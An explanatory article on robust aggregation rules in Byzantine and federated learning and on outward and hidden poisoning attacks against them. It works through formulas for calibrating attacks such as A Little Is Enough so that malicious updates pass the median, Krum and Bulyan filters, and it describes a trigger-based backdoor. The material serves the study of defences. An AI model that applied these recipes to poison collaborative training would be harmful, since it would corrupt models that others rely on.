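# Outward and hidden attacks on robust aggregation in Byzantine machine learning

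## How a server combines updates it cannot trust

Byzantine machine learning is the study of how to train a model on many machines when some of them may send false results. In distributed learning, a central server divides the training among clients (called workers in many papers), machines that each compute on their own data. Federated learning is the variant in which the data stay with the phones, hospitals or companies that hold them, and the server receives only what the clients compute. The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how generals can agree on a plan when some of them are traitors. A Byzantine client may send anything, whether because of a bug, bad data or an attacker.

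Each client sends the server a vector called its update. A server that averages the updates has no protection against bad ones, so researchers replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, a function that combines n updates into one and limits the damage from bad ones. Attackers try to defeat these rules in two broad ways. In an outward attack, they place their updates outside or around the honest ones to drag the result away. In a hidden attack, they place their updates among the honest ones, so that a filter keeps them and they bias training a little in every round. Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, named these the siege attack and the sneak attack. They argued that no single rule is sure to beat plain averaging against both, and proposed that the server build two candidate models and let the clients vote between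 them.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on given data. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly steps the other way. In the loop that most recent analyses share, round t runs as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the current model $\theta_{t-1}$ to all clients.
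2. Each honest client i draws a small random batch of its own data and computes the gradient $g_t^{(i)}$ on that batch.
3. The client mixes this gradient into a running average, its momentum, $m_t^{(i)} = \beta m_{t-1}^{(i)} + (1-\beta) g_t^{(i)}$, and sends the momentum to the server. Byzantine clients send whatever they like.
4. The server applies its aggregation rule F to the n updates and takes a step, $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma F(m_t^{(1)}, \dots, m_t^{(n)})$, where γ is the learning rate.

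Ideally, F would return the honest mean, the average of the honest clients' updates. The server cannot compute that average directly because the honest clients' identities are unknown.

Step 3 uses momentum to strengthen the defence. Gradients on small batches are noisy, and the noise spreads the honest updates apart, which makes harmful updates harder to tell from honest ones. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, showed that the honest clients' momentums draw closer together as training goes on, at least when all clients sample from the same data. But a momentum also contains old gradients, so a large β makes it lag behind the true gradient. In the paper's image-classification tests, with five Byzantine clients among 15 or 25, β = 0.99 combined with a suitable rule gave accuracy close to that of training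 without an attack, while the same rules could fail badly with β = 0.

In federated systems, the server usually contacts only a random sample of clients in each round, and each sampled client takes several training steps of its own before sending back the total change in its model.

### What the attacker may do

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes a powerful attacker, and most later work has kept that assumption. The Byzantine clients know the server's aggregation rule, know the honest clients' updates before choosing their own, and can coordinate. Yi and colleagues state explicitly that the server is honest and that Byzantine clients cannot corrupt other clients, forge their messages or block them. Few real attackers would know this much, but a guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones.

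Even so, analyses have to assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. Suppose four clients send 0, 0, 10 and 10, and two of them are Byzantine. The honest answer could be 0 or 10, but the server receives the same four numbers either way, so no rule can return the correct answer in both cases.

That assumption involves two different numbers. The true number of Byzantine clients is b, which nobody on the server's side knows. The number the operator configures the rule to tolerate is f. Many papers write f for both, which obscures the fact that the operator has to choose f without knowing b. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows that if f is below b, the error can be arbitrarily large. If f is above b, the guarantee still holds but is weaker, because the best achievable worst-case error grows in proportion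 to f/(n − b − f). With 20 clients of which two are Byzantine, that ratio is 0.125 for f = 2 and 0.5 for f = 6, so choosing f = 6 makes the bound four times worse. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports the same pattern for two newer rules.

Sampling makes it harder to choose f, because a sample can contain a larger share of Byzantine clients than the whole population does. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) first consider sampling one client per round. If a tenth of all clients are Byzantine, the chance of sampling only honest ones over 100 rounds is 0.9 to the power 100, or about 3 in 100,000. They then derive a sample size large enough to keep the number of Byzantine clients within the rule's limit in every round, at a chosen level of confidence. If a tenth of clients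 are again Byzantine and the rule tolerates three tenths of the sample, their formula gives about 75 clients per round for 99% confidence over 1,000 rounds.

### Six rules on the same five numbers

Real updates have millions of coordinates, but one coordinate is enough to show how the rules work. Suppose four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 10, and one Byzantine client sends 84. The honest mean is 4. The server sets f = 1.

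The mean of all five is 20, but the Byzantine client can move it to any value it chooses. To bring the mean to −4, for instance, the client sends −36. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client has this control over any fixed weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values in each coordinate separately and takes the middle one, which is 3 here. If the attacker sends 84 million instead of 84, the median is still 3.

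The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Here f is 1, so the server drops 1 and 84 and averages 2, 3 and 10 to get 5. The rule can fail if f is too small. If a second attacker replaces the honest 10 with another 84, the server still drops only one 84 and gets (2 + 3 + 84)/3, nearly 30. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed gradient descent with both the median and the trimmed mean. Both rules are simple and take little compute, but *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that their error bounds are not the best possible when the number of coordinates is large.

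The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. On a line it is the ordinary median, but in several dimensions it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because each coordinate has two zeros, while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the center of the triangle they form. The geometric median has no general closed formula, so servers approximate it iteratively. Neither median needs a value for f, the assumed number of Byzantine updates.

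Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the received updates unchanged. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat it. If the honest updates are 1, 2 and 3, one attacker can send 100, which pulls the average of all five updates far off, and the other can send 26.5, which is exactly that average and therefore has the smallest sum. Krum leaves out the distant updates by scoring each update on the sum of its squared distances to only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It returns the update with the lowest score. In the running example, each update is scored on two neighbours. Update 2 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and updates 1 and 3 score 5 each, so Krum returns 2. Later papers mostly use a variant that counts n − f neighbours including the update itself, which means three others here.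 Updates 1, 2 and 3 then score 86, 66 and 54, and the rule returns 3. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of keeping one.

Centred clipping comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). The server starts from a guess v, typically the previous round's result, and computes the difference between each update and v. It shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, then adds the average of the differences to v. It may repeat these steps. With v = 0 and τ = 5, the five differences become 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, so the result is 3.2. One of n clients can move the result by at most τ/n in a pass. The same cap slows recovery from a bad guess. Starting from v = 40, one pass reaches only 37. Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that, unlike the other rules, this one needs both a starting guess of known quality and a bound on the noise.

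Apart from the plain mean, these rules all assume that honest updates lie close together, so they treat an update far from the others as suspect. If the client that sent 84 is honest and merely holds unusual data, the right answer is 20, and every robust rule above misses it by 15 or more. But bounding the error requires some similarity among the honest clients, because the server cannot tell a Byzantine client from an honest one with an outlying loss (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*).

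### Two yardsticks for a rule

If a rule assumes that honest updates are close together, a fair test compares its error with how close they really are. Two such tests recur in the literature. Both require a bound on the error for every group S of n − f updates, with average $\bar{x}_S$, because any such group might be the honest one.

Farhadkhani and colleagues call a rule (f, λ)-resilient averaging if, for any n vectors and every such group,

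$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j \in S} \|x_i - x_j\|.$$

The right-hand side is λ times the diameter of the group, the distance between its two most distant members. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the diameter with the variance and squared the error. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

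In the running example, the median outputs 3. If the honest group is 1, 2, 3, 10, as it actually is, the error is 1, the diameter is 9 and the variance is 12.5. The ratio of error to diameter is then 0.11, and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.08. But the server must also allow for an honest group of 2, 3, 10, 84, whose average is 24.75. That group gives ratios of 0.27 and 0.40, the highest among the five possible groups. The coefficients λ and κ must be at least as large as the first and second ratios, respectively, for every possible group and every set of inputs. Neither coefficient can be zero when f is at least 1.

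The choice between diameter and standard deviation matters most when a few honest clients send updates far from the rest. If 99 honest clients send 0 and one sends 10, the diameter is 10 but the standard deviation is about 1. With both coefficients equal to 1, the definition based on diameter allows an error of 10, while the one based on standard deviation allows an error of about 1. This is one reason why λ is used mainly in work where all clients draw on the same data, and κ in work where they do not.

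The table gives proven upper bounds on κ for the six rules. The bound for Krum comes from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The bound for centred clipping comes from Gaucher and colleagues, who treat the rule as a form of the Huber estimator from robust statistics. The other bounds come from the line of work that Allouah and colleagues began.

| Rule | Output on 1, 2, 3, 10, 84 | Upper bound on κ | Bound for n = 20, f = 2 |
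|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | none | none |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3 | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 5 | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | 5.1 |
| Krum | 2 (original), 3 (variant) | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.6 |
| Centred clipping | 3.2 (one pass) | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.29 |

As f/n shrinks towards zero, the bounds for the trimmed mean and centred clipping shrink with it, while those for Krum and the two medians level off at 4 or more. A rule that returns one update or a middle point loses much of the benefit of averaging, even when almost every client is honest. Allouah and colleagues found a partial fix called nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours before applying the rule. This lowers the bound for Krum from about 6 to 0.6 when the rule tolerates one Byzantine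 client in 100, but does not improve it when the rule tolerates two in 20.

These figures are upper bounds, and the rules' true coefficients may be much lower. Any number larger than a valid κ is also a valid κ, so Bareilles and colleagues defined κ* as the smallest one that works and showed that some values published as tight are loose. For Krum with n = 20 and f = 2, κ* lies between 1 and 6.6. Ranking rules by their published κ is therefore less reliable than the formulas suggest. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust in this sense, years after practitioners had come to prefer it to Krum.

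### Why more rounds do not remove the error

The last ingredient is a measure of heterogeneity, the differences between honest clients' data. The standard one is a number G such that, at every model θ, the variance of the honest clients' gradients is at most G²:

$$\frac{1}{n-b} \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

Here n − b is the number of honest clients, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on client i's data, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of the honest clients' losses. If all honest clients hold the same data, G is zero.

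Leave batch noise aside for a moment. By the definition of κ, the squared error of the aggregate in any round is then at most κG². Early in training, the true gradient is much larger than this error and the server makes progress anyway. Close to the best model the gradient shrinks, but the error need not, and once the two are of similar size the attacker can cancel the remaining progress. Allouah and colleagues proved that after T rounds with exact gradients, the server can pick out a model $\hat\theta$ for which

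$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T},$$

where L measures how quickly the gradients can change and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Twice as many rounds halve the second term and leave the first where it was.

For example, suppose the model is a single parameter θ and four honest clients have targets 1, 2, 3 and 10. Each honest client's loss is half the squared distance from θ to its target, so their average loss is lowest at θ = 4. A fifth, Byzantine client behaves as if its target were 84, and the server aggregates the gradients with the median. The median gradient is θ − 3 in every round, so training settles at 3, however long it runs. If all the honest targets had been 3, that would have been the correct result.

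Batch noise adds a second error, which needs a different remedy. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that without momentum the permanent error contains a term of order κσ², where σ² bounds the noise variance, as well as the term of order κG². Momentum removes the κσ² term but not the κG² term. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits with 17 clients and no attack, using the robust rules alone. When the clients held similar data but used batches of one example, momentum raised accuracy to the level of ordinary averaging. When they held very different data and used large batches, momentum made almost no difference, and accuracy stayed below that of ordinary averaging.

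Their analysis uses a broader measure of heterogeneity, which has become common because a fixed G fails even for simple least-squares regression. The measure lets the spread among honest clients grow with the gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2$. The permanent error is then of order κG²/(1 − κB²), and the guarantee requires κB² to be less than 1. With κ = 0.25 and B² = 2, the denominator doubles the error. The largest share of Byzantine clients that any method can withstand also falls, from one half to at most 1/(2 + B²), or a quarter when B² = 2. Gaucher and colleagues take this limit from earlier work.

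Ruan and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so no formula based on κ alone can guarantee a lower error floor. Their proof uses a rule designed to make the largest error κ allows in every round. Another rule with the same κ may do better on real data.

The definitions remain in use in two papers from September 2026. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* assumes an (f, κ)-robust rule throughout. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* keeps κ but drops the fixed B². In its regression setting, the corresponding coefficient shrinks as clients use larger fresh batches of data.

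## Attacks that pull the aggregate outward

### One client controls a plain mean

Suppose an attacker wants the mean of n updates to equal some target u. If it knows the sum of the other n − 1 updates, it sends

$$x = n\,u - \sum_{\text{others}} x_i.$$

When the server adds up all n updates, the other clients' updates cancel and nu remains, so dividing by n gives u. The −36 in the running example is 5 × (−4) − 16. The calculation works in every coordinate at once, so one client in a thousand can determine the whole update.

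The proof by Blanchard and colleagues works the same way for weighted sums. An attacker with weight λ subtracts the other clients' weighted sum from the target u, divides by λ, and sends the result, so a smaller weight only makes the vector it sends longer. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would need to know which client is the attacker.

An attacker that cannot see the other updates can still move the mean any distance, though less precisely. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, measure this effect with the sensitivity curve from classical statistics, which is n times the change in a rule's output when one extra value z joins the n − 1 honest ones. For the mean, the curve equals z minus the honest mean, so it has no bound. For the median, suppose the honest values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, with median 2.5. Adding any value above 3 raises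 the median to 3, and adding any value below 2 lowers it to 2, so the curve stays between −2.5 and 2.5. Among the classical rules that use the data at all, the median has the smallest worst-case sensitivity.

The weakness of the mean is a problem for federated systems that use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the average of the updates. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates the geometric median by running several secure averages in sequence with changing weights, which takes about three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. The method tolerates corrupted updates only if the corrupted clients follow the protocol during the averaging. If they can send false values during the averaging too, no rule built from secure averages is robust, because each step is a mean that one client can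 control.

### Random noise, flipped signs and the omniscient attack

Experiments mostly use a few standard attacks and rarely the exact formula above. These attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker has to know. To compare them, suppose there are 35 clients, 14 of them Byzantine (the largest share Yi and colleagues test), and that every client would send the same vector g if it were honest.

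| Attack | What each attacker sends | What it must know | Mean of all 35 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, normal length | random vector as long as g | the usual length of an update | 0.6g plus noise about 0.11 times as long as g |
| Gaussian, large | random vector, standard deviation 200 per coordinate | nothing | 0.6g plus noise of about 21 per coordinate |
| Sign flipping | −g | its own update | 0.2g |
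| Omniscient, calibrated | −4g | the honest updates | −g |
| Omniscient, extreme | −10²⁰ times the sum of the honest updates | the honest updates | about −8.4 × 10²⁰ g |

In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) test the large Gaussian attack with six of 20 clients as attackers. It ruins a plain mean because the noise is far larger than any ordinary gradient. Yi and colleagues instead give the random vectors the same length as genuine updates. In a model with many parameters, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to g and to one another, so 14 of them mostly cancel. Their directions also change each round, and Schroth and colleagues note that attacks in random directions can cancel over time. This version mainly shortens the server's steps by 40%, and training with a plain mean can still succeed.

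In sign flipping, each attacker computes its update as an honest client would and sends the negative. The 14 flipped updates cancel 14 of the 21 honest ones:

$$\frac{21g - 14g}{35} = 0.2\,g.$$

The mean keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its proper length. In general the factor is (n − 2b)/n, which stays positive as long as honest clients are in the majority. A learning rate five times higher would restore the length, but it would also amplify the batch noise in the updates, which flipping does not reduce. If the noise is independent across clients, the ratio of signal to noise in the mean falls to about a quarter of what the 21 honest clients would give on their own.

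Attackers can also scale the flipped vector, as *ByGARS* (2020) describes. If each attacker sends −sg, the mean is (21 − 14s)g/35. This is zero at s = 1.5 and points opposite to g for larger s. *ByGARS* also describes a variant in which the attacker multiplies its gradient by a new random number each round.

The omniscient attack uses knowledge of the honest updates to push training backwards. Researchers usually trace it to Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the published version of the paper that introduced Krum. Later papers use the name for attacks of very different strength. Xie and colleagues describe attackers that send the sum of all gradients multiplied by a large negative number, and *Phocas* (2018) sets that number to −10²⁰. Yi and colleagues use a factor of 2n/b, where b of the n participants are attackers, which is 5 for 14 attackers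 among 35. If every honest update is g, each attacker then sends g − 5g = −4g, and the mean is (21g − 56g)/35 = −g, so the server takes a step of the correct length in the opposite direction. The mean is −g for any number of attackers, although a smaller group has to send longer vectors.

If the server can inspect individual updates, a simple limit on their length would catch the extreme omniscient attack and the large Gaussian one. Surviving factors of 10²⁰ is therefore an easier test than it sounds. The limit would not catch plain sign flipping, whose vectors have ordinary lengths.

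### What outward attackers still achieve against robust rules

Against a robust rule, attackers eventually gain nothing more by sending larger values, but they still gain by all sending values on the same side of the honest ones. For example, suppose that in a single coordinate the 21 honest clients send the integers from 1 to 21, whose mean is 11, and the 14 attackers all send one million.

Suppose the honest values are the numbers 1 to 21 and 14 attackers each send a million. The median of these 35 values is the 18th smallest, which is 18 because the attackers occupy the top 14 places. Without the attack, the median would be 11. A trimmed mean with f = 14 drops the 14 largest values, which removes every attacker, but it also drops the 14 smallest, which are the honest values 1 to 14. It averages the top third of the honest values, 15 to 21, and also returns 18. The plain mean is about 400,000.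 If the attackers send a billion instead, the plain mean grows a thousandfold and the two robust rules still return 18.

The error of 7 is 1.2 times the standard deviation of the honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the expected error is about one standard deviation for either rule, but less even data can make it larger. If 17 honest clients send 0 and four send 1, the attackers can make the median return 1 when the honest mean is 0.19. That error is 2.06 standard deviations, the most that 14 attackers can cause against the median of 35 values. The maximum for the trimmed mean is 1.41 standard deviations, which occurs when 14 honest clients send 0 and seven send 1. Yi and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 2 here. The square root of 2 is 1.41, so no rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than the trimmed mean, relative to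 the honest spread.

An error of one standard deviation can be enough to reverse training. Suppose the honest updates in some coordinate average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, which is mild noise for small batches. Attackers that send very large negative values move the median to about −0.45, so the server changes that parameter in the wrong direction. They can do the same in every coordinate where the noise exceeds the signal. The extreme omniscient attack does this because each of its coordinates has the opposite sign to the honest sum. Larger batches and momentum reduce the spread of the honest updates, which limits how far attackers can move the aggregate.

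The geometric median, the point that minimises the total distance to all updates, limits the damage for a different reason. Every update pulls it with the same force, however far away the update is. Fourteen distant attackers on one side therefore exert 14 units of pull, and the median moves until the 21 honest updates pull back equally hard. If the honest noise is spread over many dimensions, the median settles about 0.9 times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is. The guarantee is much weaker. Pillutla and colleagues use a classical bound that limits the error to 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) times the distance from the honest mean to the farthest honest update, where θ is the corrupted share. The factor is 2.25 when 10% of the clients are corrupt, 6 at 40% and 51 at 49%.

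Centred clipping shortens the attackers' vectors without changing their direction. In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) criticise clipping because the shortened vectors can still overpower the honest direction. If the starting guess is zero and every update is longer than the radius τ, clipping can leave 21 vectors of length τ pointing along g and 14 pointing against it. This turns the omniscient attack into sign flipping, and the average of the clipped vectors has length 0.2τ.

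Krum handles distant attackers well. With n = 35 and f = 14, it scores each update by its distance to its 19 nearest neighbours. Even if all 14 attackers send the same vector, each has only 13 others beside it, so its score must include at least six distant honest updates and is too poor for it to be selected. Krum then returns an honest update, and the remaining error is that client's distance from the honest mean. *PIRATE* (2019) summarises experiments in which a third of the clients were omniscient attackers and Krum's error rate was almost the same as with none. But Krum can perform worse than other robust rules because it returns a single update. In the Gaussian test of Xie and colleagues, it was among the worst of the robust rules, while the geometric median trained as if there were no attack and the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower.

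Xie and colleagues also consider an attacker that corrupts data on the network instead of taking over clients. It can change a few coordinates in every client's update, which the usual assumptions rule out. Krum then fails no matter how it scores the updates, because it returns one client's update unchanged and every update contains a corrupted coordinate. The coordinate-wise median still works if fewer than half of the values in each coordinate are corrupt.

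### The siege arrangement

Yi and colleagues illustrate outward attacks with a two-dimensional example. Seven honest clients send updates scattered around their mean, (0, 0). Four Byzantine clients place their updates around this group, and the server's rule tolerates f = 5. The attackers must place their updates unevenly, because four updates at equal distances in opposite directions would cancel out.

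Suppose that seven honest updates lie within 3 of the origin and four attackers send (21, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10). The malicious updates sum to (11, 0), so they add (1, 0) to the mean of all 11 updates. If the attackers multiply their vectors by a thousand, they add (1000, 0) to the mean.

Attackers targeting only the median do better to gather on one side of the honest updates than to surround them. In the first coordinate of this example, one attacker is far above the honest values, one is far below and two are at zero, so the median hardly moves. If all four had sent (21, 0), the median in that coordinate would have been the second-highest of the seven honest values.

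Yi and colleagues use the name siege attack more broadly, for malicious updates that lie outside the distribution of the honest ones. The omniscient attack with a large factor clearly qualifies. Sign flipping can start as an outward attack and become a hidden one, because the distance between g and −g is 2‖g‖, which shrinks with the gradient. Early in training, this distance may be large enough to put the flipped updates outside the honest distribution. Once batch noise exceeds the distance, the flipped updates lie among the honest ones.

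Most defences target outward attacks, which Yi and colleagues attribute to the damage these attacks can do. Updates outside the honest group can add unlimited bias to a mean, whereas the variance of the honest updates limits the bias attackers can add from inside it. Outward attacks were the obvious problem to solve first, since a single client could destroy a model in one round. But this focus led defences to assume that attackers would make large changes. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), who introduced the "A Little Is Enough" attack, observed that most earlier defences therefore discarded values far from the mean.

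## Attacks that hide among honest updates

How far a hidden attacker can move its updates from the honest ones before a filter removes them depends on how the aggregation rule measures closeness, which varies among robust rules.

### Three meanings of "inside"

A malicious update can lie inside the honest group in any of these senses:

- It is in the convex hull if it is a weighted average of honest updates, with no negative weights. The hull of three updates in a plane is the triangle between them.
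- It is in the coordinate ranges if each of its values lies between the lowest and highest honest values in that coordinate. The median and the trimmed mean look for values outside these ranges.
- It is within typical distance if it is no farther from the honest updates than they are from one another. Krum relies on distances of this kind.

Suppose the honest updates are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and an attacker sends (9, 9). Both coordinates of the attacker's update lie within the honest range of 0 to 10. The update is at most 12.7 from any honest update, while two of the honest updates are 14.1 apart. But it lies well outside the triangle formed by the honest updates.

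The gaps between these tests are much wider in high dimensions. Suppose a model has a million parameters and 100 honest clients, each of which sends the honest mean plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Each honest update then lies at a distance R of about √1,000,000, or 1,000, from the mean, and any two honest updates lie about 1.41R, or 1,414, apart.

Attackers can hide in this empty middle. If they shift an update a distance r from the mean, it lies about √(r² + R²) from each honest update. If r is less than R, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than those are to each other.

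| Malicious update | Distance to honest updates | In the coordinate ranges? | Within typical distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with one coordinate changed by 500 | 1,118 | no | yes |
| Mean, with every coordinate shifted by 0.5 | 1,118 | yes | yes |
| Mean, with every coordinate shifted by 1.5 | 1,803 | in 99.9% of coordinates | no |

*SpectralKrum* (2025) warns about updates like the one in the last row, which are small in every coordinate but large overall.

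All three updates lie outside the convex hull, but so would the update of a new honest client. A hundred points span at most 99 of the million dimensions, and a new noisy point almost never falls in that subspace. A server therefore cannot use the hull as a filter. Attackers can also stay inside the hull, for example by copying one honest client in every round, as in the mimic attack.

### One bad coordinate and the Bulyan defence

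*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) attacked Krum with an update like the one in the first row. According to *Cronus* (2019), the attacker sets one coordinate to a large value and every other coordinate to the honest average. The small differences between honest updates across all million coordinates add up to about the same distance as the attacker's one large difference.

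In the example above, Krum selects a lone attacker's update as long as the changed coordinate is less than 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. Colluding attackers can move the coordinate further. If 14 of 35 clients send the same malicious vector, Krum scores each copy on 19 neighbours, of which 13 are identical to it and only six are honest updates. An honest update has a worse score near the mean because all 19 of its neighbours are far away. Krum therefore selects a copy as long as the copies are less than about 2.3R from the mean, or 2,300 standard deviations in a single coordinate. It returns that copy unchanged, so the bad value goes directly into the model.

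Krum's convergence proof does not prevent this. As El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out, training can converge and still produce a useless model. Their remedy, Bulyan, filters whole updates first and single coordinates afterwards:

1. The server runs Krum on all n updates and moves the winner into a selection set.
2. It runs Krum again on the remaining updates, and repeats this until the set contains n − 2f of them.
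3. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values, keeps the n − 4f values closest to that median, and averages them.

With seven clients and f = 1, for example, the server selects five updates and averages three values per coordinate. If the malicious update is among the five, the attacked coordinate might contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500. The median is 3, so the server averages the three closest values, 2, 3 and 4, and gets 3.

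Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 because honest clients must form a majority of the selection set and each run of Krum needs enough updates. It can therefore tolerate attackers making up just under a quarter of clients, compared with almost half for the median. *SpectralKrum* notes that small groups may not meet this condition. For example, a group of six hospitals could not use Bulyan even against one attacker.

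El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that an attacker can move any single coordinate of Bulyan's output by at most on the order of R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. In the running example this is about 1, the ordinary noise of one coordinate. But moving all million coordinates by 1 moves the result a distance of 1,000.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) shows that an attack designed for Krum can also work against Bulyan. The malicious clients send nearly identical models that move against the direction of honest training, as far as possible while Krum still selects one of them. The paper tested this attack on Bulyan with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, which is within Bulyan's limit. The error rate on handwritten digits rose by 165% when the attackers knew the honest models, and by about 150% when they knew only their own.

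### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, made small changes to every coordinate. Each malicious client sends

$$x_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$$

in coordinate j, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. The attack depends on choosing z large enough to do damage but small enough to pass the filter.

To find z, start with the median. The attackers want their own value to be the median, which requires a majority of clients at or beyond it. They have b clients of their own, so they need

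$$s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - b$$

honest clients whose noise happens to take them even farther out. With n = 50 and b = 24, a majority is 26, so s = 2.

The attackers then look for the value that about two honest clients will exceed. Baruch and colleagues first did this by setting Φ(z) = (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. This gives 48/50 = 0.96 and z = 1.75. But only 26 of the clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one client, not two. Schroth and colleagues give a version that counts only honest clients:

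$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n-b-s}{n-b} = \frac{24}{26} \approx 0.923, \qquad z \approx 1.43.$$

If the noise follows a bell curve, at least two honest clients lie beyond the malicious value in about 60% of coordinates when z = 1.43, and in 28% when z = 1.75. In the other coordinates, the attackers still pull the median towards their value but do not fully control it.

If all clients sample from the same data, the attackers can estimate μ and σ without seeing the honest clients' updates, by computing honest updates on their own machines. They also do not need to know the server's rule, because the same vector can work against several rules. Krum may select this vector even when only one malicious client sends it, because it lies in the empty middle of the honest group.

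Bulyan's selection step makes the attackers' task easier. With 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, controlling the median of all 51 values requires 14 of the 39 honest values to lie beyond the malicious ones, which limits z to about 0.36. But if Krum selects all 12 malicious updates for Bulyan's selection set of 27, only two of the 15 honest updates in the set need to lie beyond them, and z can rise to about 1.11.

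Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They first measured how much accuracy falls when every client applies the shift and the server takes a plain average. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% to 89.0% with z = 0.5 and to 77.8% with z = 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to 28.4% and 17.5% at the same values of z. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to greater disagreement among clients on the harder task, which makes one standard deviation a larger change.

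The experiments then limited the attackers to a minority of clients. They also tested a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker can trigger later. In one test, the malicious clients taught the model to label any image with a bright square in one corner as class 0. The clients trained a backdoored model while penalising large changes, then clipped each parameter to within z standard deviations (zσ) of the mean.

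| Rule | Loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 (20% attackers, z = 1) | Backdoor success on CIFAR-10 (24%, z = 0.2) | Backdoor success on MNIST (24%, z = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 7.3% | 36.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 100% |

The accuracy losses are relative to 59.6%, so Krum's final accuracy was about 20%. With 5% of clients malicious, Krum's accuracy still fell by a third. The backdoor on MNIST reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an operator watching accuracy would have had little reason to suspect it.

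The plain mean did best because it diluted the attack. If 24% of clients shift their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, the mean shifts by only 0.36 standard deviations. The mean is still not safe, because with a larger z and more weight on the backdoor, the attack reached 100% backdoor success against it on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues also suggest a mixed attack, in which one malicious client sends a huge update in case the server uses plain averaging, while the others stay hidden.

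In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether its result was a tautology, since the paper shows defences failing outside their own assumptions. Krum's original proof assumes that honest noise is small compared with the gradient. But the paper's experiments used ordinary networks and a batch size of 83 for MNIST, so the assumption can fail in normal training. The abstract of the published version states that the attack needs high enough variance between the clients' gradients.

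### Inner-product manipulation

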